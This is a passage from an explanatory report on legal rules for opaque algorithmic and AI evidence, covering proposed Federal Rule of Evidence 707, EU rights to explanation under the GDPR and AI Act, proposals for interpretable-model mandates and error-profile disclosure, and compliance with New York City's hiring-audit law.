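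The draft note accompanying the rule lists questions for the judge, including whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the other side has had access to it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not proved it reliable. But the party can still show reliability by having an expert describe the system's training and by producing evidence such as validation studies that show a low error rate.

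The draft would therefore admit a black box such as a neural network if it had good test results, much as Alex John London would let doctors use one. Good test results are probably the most a court can require of facial recognition, but they are not enough for a points-based tool, because validation studies cannot reveal a mistake in a particular defendant's record. The question about the other side's access could fill that gap, but a judge would only have to consider it.

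Rule 707 would also not apply to most of the decisions in which opaque models have caused problems. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally do not apply to arrest warrants, bail or sentencing, so the new rule would not have covered a COMPAS score or the warrant for Angela Lipps, even in a federal case. It would not bind state courts, which hear most criminal cases, unless the states adopted the same rule. It could help at trial, because a judge would have to examine the evidence before the jury heard it.

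#### The decision to wait

The committee agreed on 7 May 2026 that the changes would require a new round of public comment, then decided not to start one. It planned to consult experts in the autumn, partly to find out whether the courts need the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to ask the experts appearing in the autumn whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Deepfakes raise the separate problem of whether a recording is genuine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck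 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. For now, federal courts must apply their existing rules to AI evidence.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

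The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The firm might meet its duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the firm claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to a regulator or a court, which would weigh her interests against the firm's.

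An explanation of how different data would have changed the result resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and both may omit the incorrect entry. It works best alongside the GDPR's right to see one's personal data, because the customer can then check every entry.

The ruling helps criminal defendants much less, because the GDPR does not cover the work of police, prosecutors and prisons in criminal cases. A separate 2016 directive covers that work, but its right of access does not include the logic of a decision. In a 2022 case brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains, however, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not use self-learning systems to screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It reasoned partly that people might be unable to find out why such a program had flagged them, which could deprive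 them of an effective legal challenge.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further into criminal justice, because it applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including tools for assessing the risk of reoffending and for helping judges apply the law. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR's does not. But the explanation comes only after the decision and only if the person asks, and the organisation does not have to provide the formula or other records where a fault might be found.

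Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for the listed high-risk systems until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Under such a delay, the right would formally be in force, but organisations could argue that it did not yet cover their systems.

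### Proposals for stronger rules

#### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin has proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The first mandate would apply before a tool is used on any defendant, and would require replacing COMPAS if a court accepted that three readable rules predict about as well. Elsewhere, its effect would depend on how close two models' performance must be to count as equal. In Kentucky, the XGBoost black box beat the best interpretable model by less than 0.01 AUC on two-year predictions. The mandate would forbid that black box only if it ignored differences this small. A legislature would have to set the margin and decide whether a model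 with dozens of charts is interpretable enough.

The mandate would also work only if independent researchers could get the data to look for the better model, because a seller has little reason to search hard for a formula that would make its product illegal.

The weaker mandate produces a document, but an agency could read it before spending money. The Catalan prison service would have learned from it that a black box was barely more accurate than a points table. An agency could still ignore the comparison, or a seller could make the interpretable model look bad by building it carelessly.

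#### A right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin want judges and lawmakers to recognise a right to interpretable AI in criminal cases. They base this right on the constitutional guarantees of a fair trial and equal protection and on the rules for scientific evidence. The presumption would favour a model that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand, and the government would need strong evidence to justify using any other kind. This would reverse the burden in *Wakefield*, where the defendant had to justify access.

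Their argument depends heavily on the evidence about accuracy. Courts have hesitated to order disclosure because they believed it would deprive the public of an effective tool. If a readable model predicts just as well, the government loses its main reason for refusing to use one, and the defendant's interest in checking the evidence should prevail. The argument is persuasive for risk scores. For face matching, however, the government could probably meet its burden, and the defendant would then need some other protection, such as a rule against arrests based on a match alone.

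#### Error patterns as a trigger

Cofone and Strandburg would require agencies and companies to disclose more, in stages, starting with an *error profile* that shows how a system's mistakes are distributed across groups. A strong disparity between groups, or many more mistakes in one direction than the other, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The system's owner could rebut that presumption by explaining the pattern. If the explanation failed, a court or regulator could order further disclosure and decide whether to make it to the public, to the people affected or only to an independent expert.

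COMPAS in Broward County would set off this trigger because its false positive rates differed by race. So would RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, which missed most people who reoffended but wrongly flagged few of those who did not. Many sound tools would also set it off, because a calibrated score usually has unequal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. This is tolerable because the trigger leads to a request for an explanation, not a finding of discrimination.

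The trigger can miss errors in two ways. An owner could measure errors against the wrong outcome, such as patients' bills instead of their illnesses. The selective labels problem also hides false positives among people whom a court detained, because no one can observe what they would have done if released.

### The rules applied to known errors

To show more clearly how the rules differ, the table applies each one to errors that people eventually found, even if the rule did not cover the case.

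| Error | Written warning, as in *Loomis* | Access to data and calculations, as in Idaho | Published error profile | Explanation on request, as in Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer on Rodriguez's parole form | No help | Would show its effect on the score | Too small to appear | Might reveal it after the refusal |
| Swapped formulas in the Dutch tool OxRec | No help | Would reveal them if someone recalculated a score | Would show poor predictions after enough cases | Unlikely to reveal them |
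| Health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness | No help | Might reveal the choice of outcome | Only if measured against illness | Unlikely to reveal it |
| False face match that led to Lipps's arrest | Might prompt a check | Unlikely to help | No help in one case | Too late to prevent the arrest |

Access to the data and calculations helps with the widest range of errors, because individuals can use it to correct their own scores and researchers can use it to study the whole tool. A published error profile is better at revealing problems when no defendant has the time or money to investigate. Disclosure rules of any kind do little about false face matches.

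### Whether organisations comply

The best-studied disclosure law for algorithms is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year, publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

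These figures, under 5 percent in each case, do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law leaves employers to judge whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" instead of "non-compliance".

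The New York State Comptroller had better access and published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but the city's telephone service misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Job applicants are also unlikely to complain about software if nobody has told them an employer used it.

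Even full compliance would reveal few errors. The audits report an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

Impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most selected group that it selects

If a tool selects 30 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. This may indicate discrimination, but it does not show whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

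Compliance in policing may be no better. Garrett and Rudin cite a report that New York City's police repeatedly failed to make disclosures that the city's rules on surveillance technology required.

People who can enforce a right in court do not have to depend on an agency's inspectors, but enforcement can be slow. The Austrian customer in C-203/22 had already won a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information. The firm gave her nothing further, and the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought she had received enough. She had to go back to court, which led to the 2025 judgment.

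Criminal courts can impose a quicker sanction by excluding evidence if prosecutors do not produce the software behind it. This threat gives prosecutors a reason to press the seller for access, or to buy from a company that allows it. The threat is weaker where appeal courts hesitate to let judges exclude the evidence, as the Ohio Court of Appeals did over Cybercheck in *State v. Carr*. It also does not help defendants who plead guilty before anyone asks how the software works.
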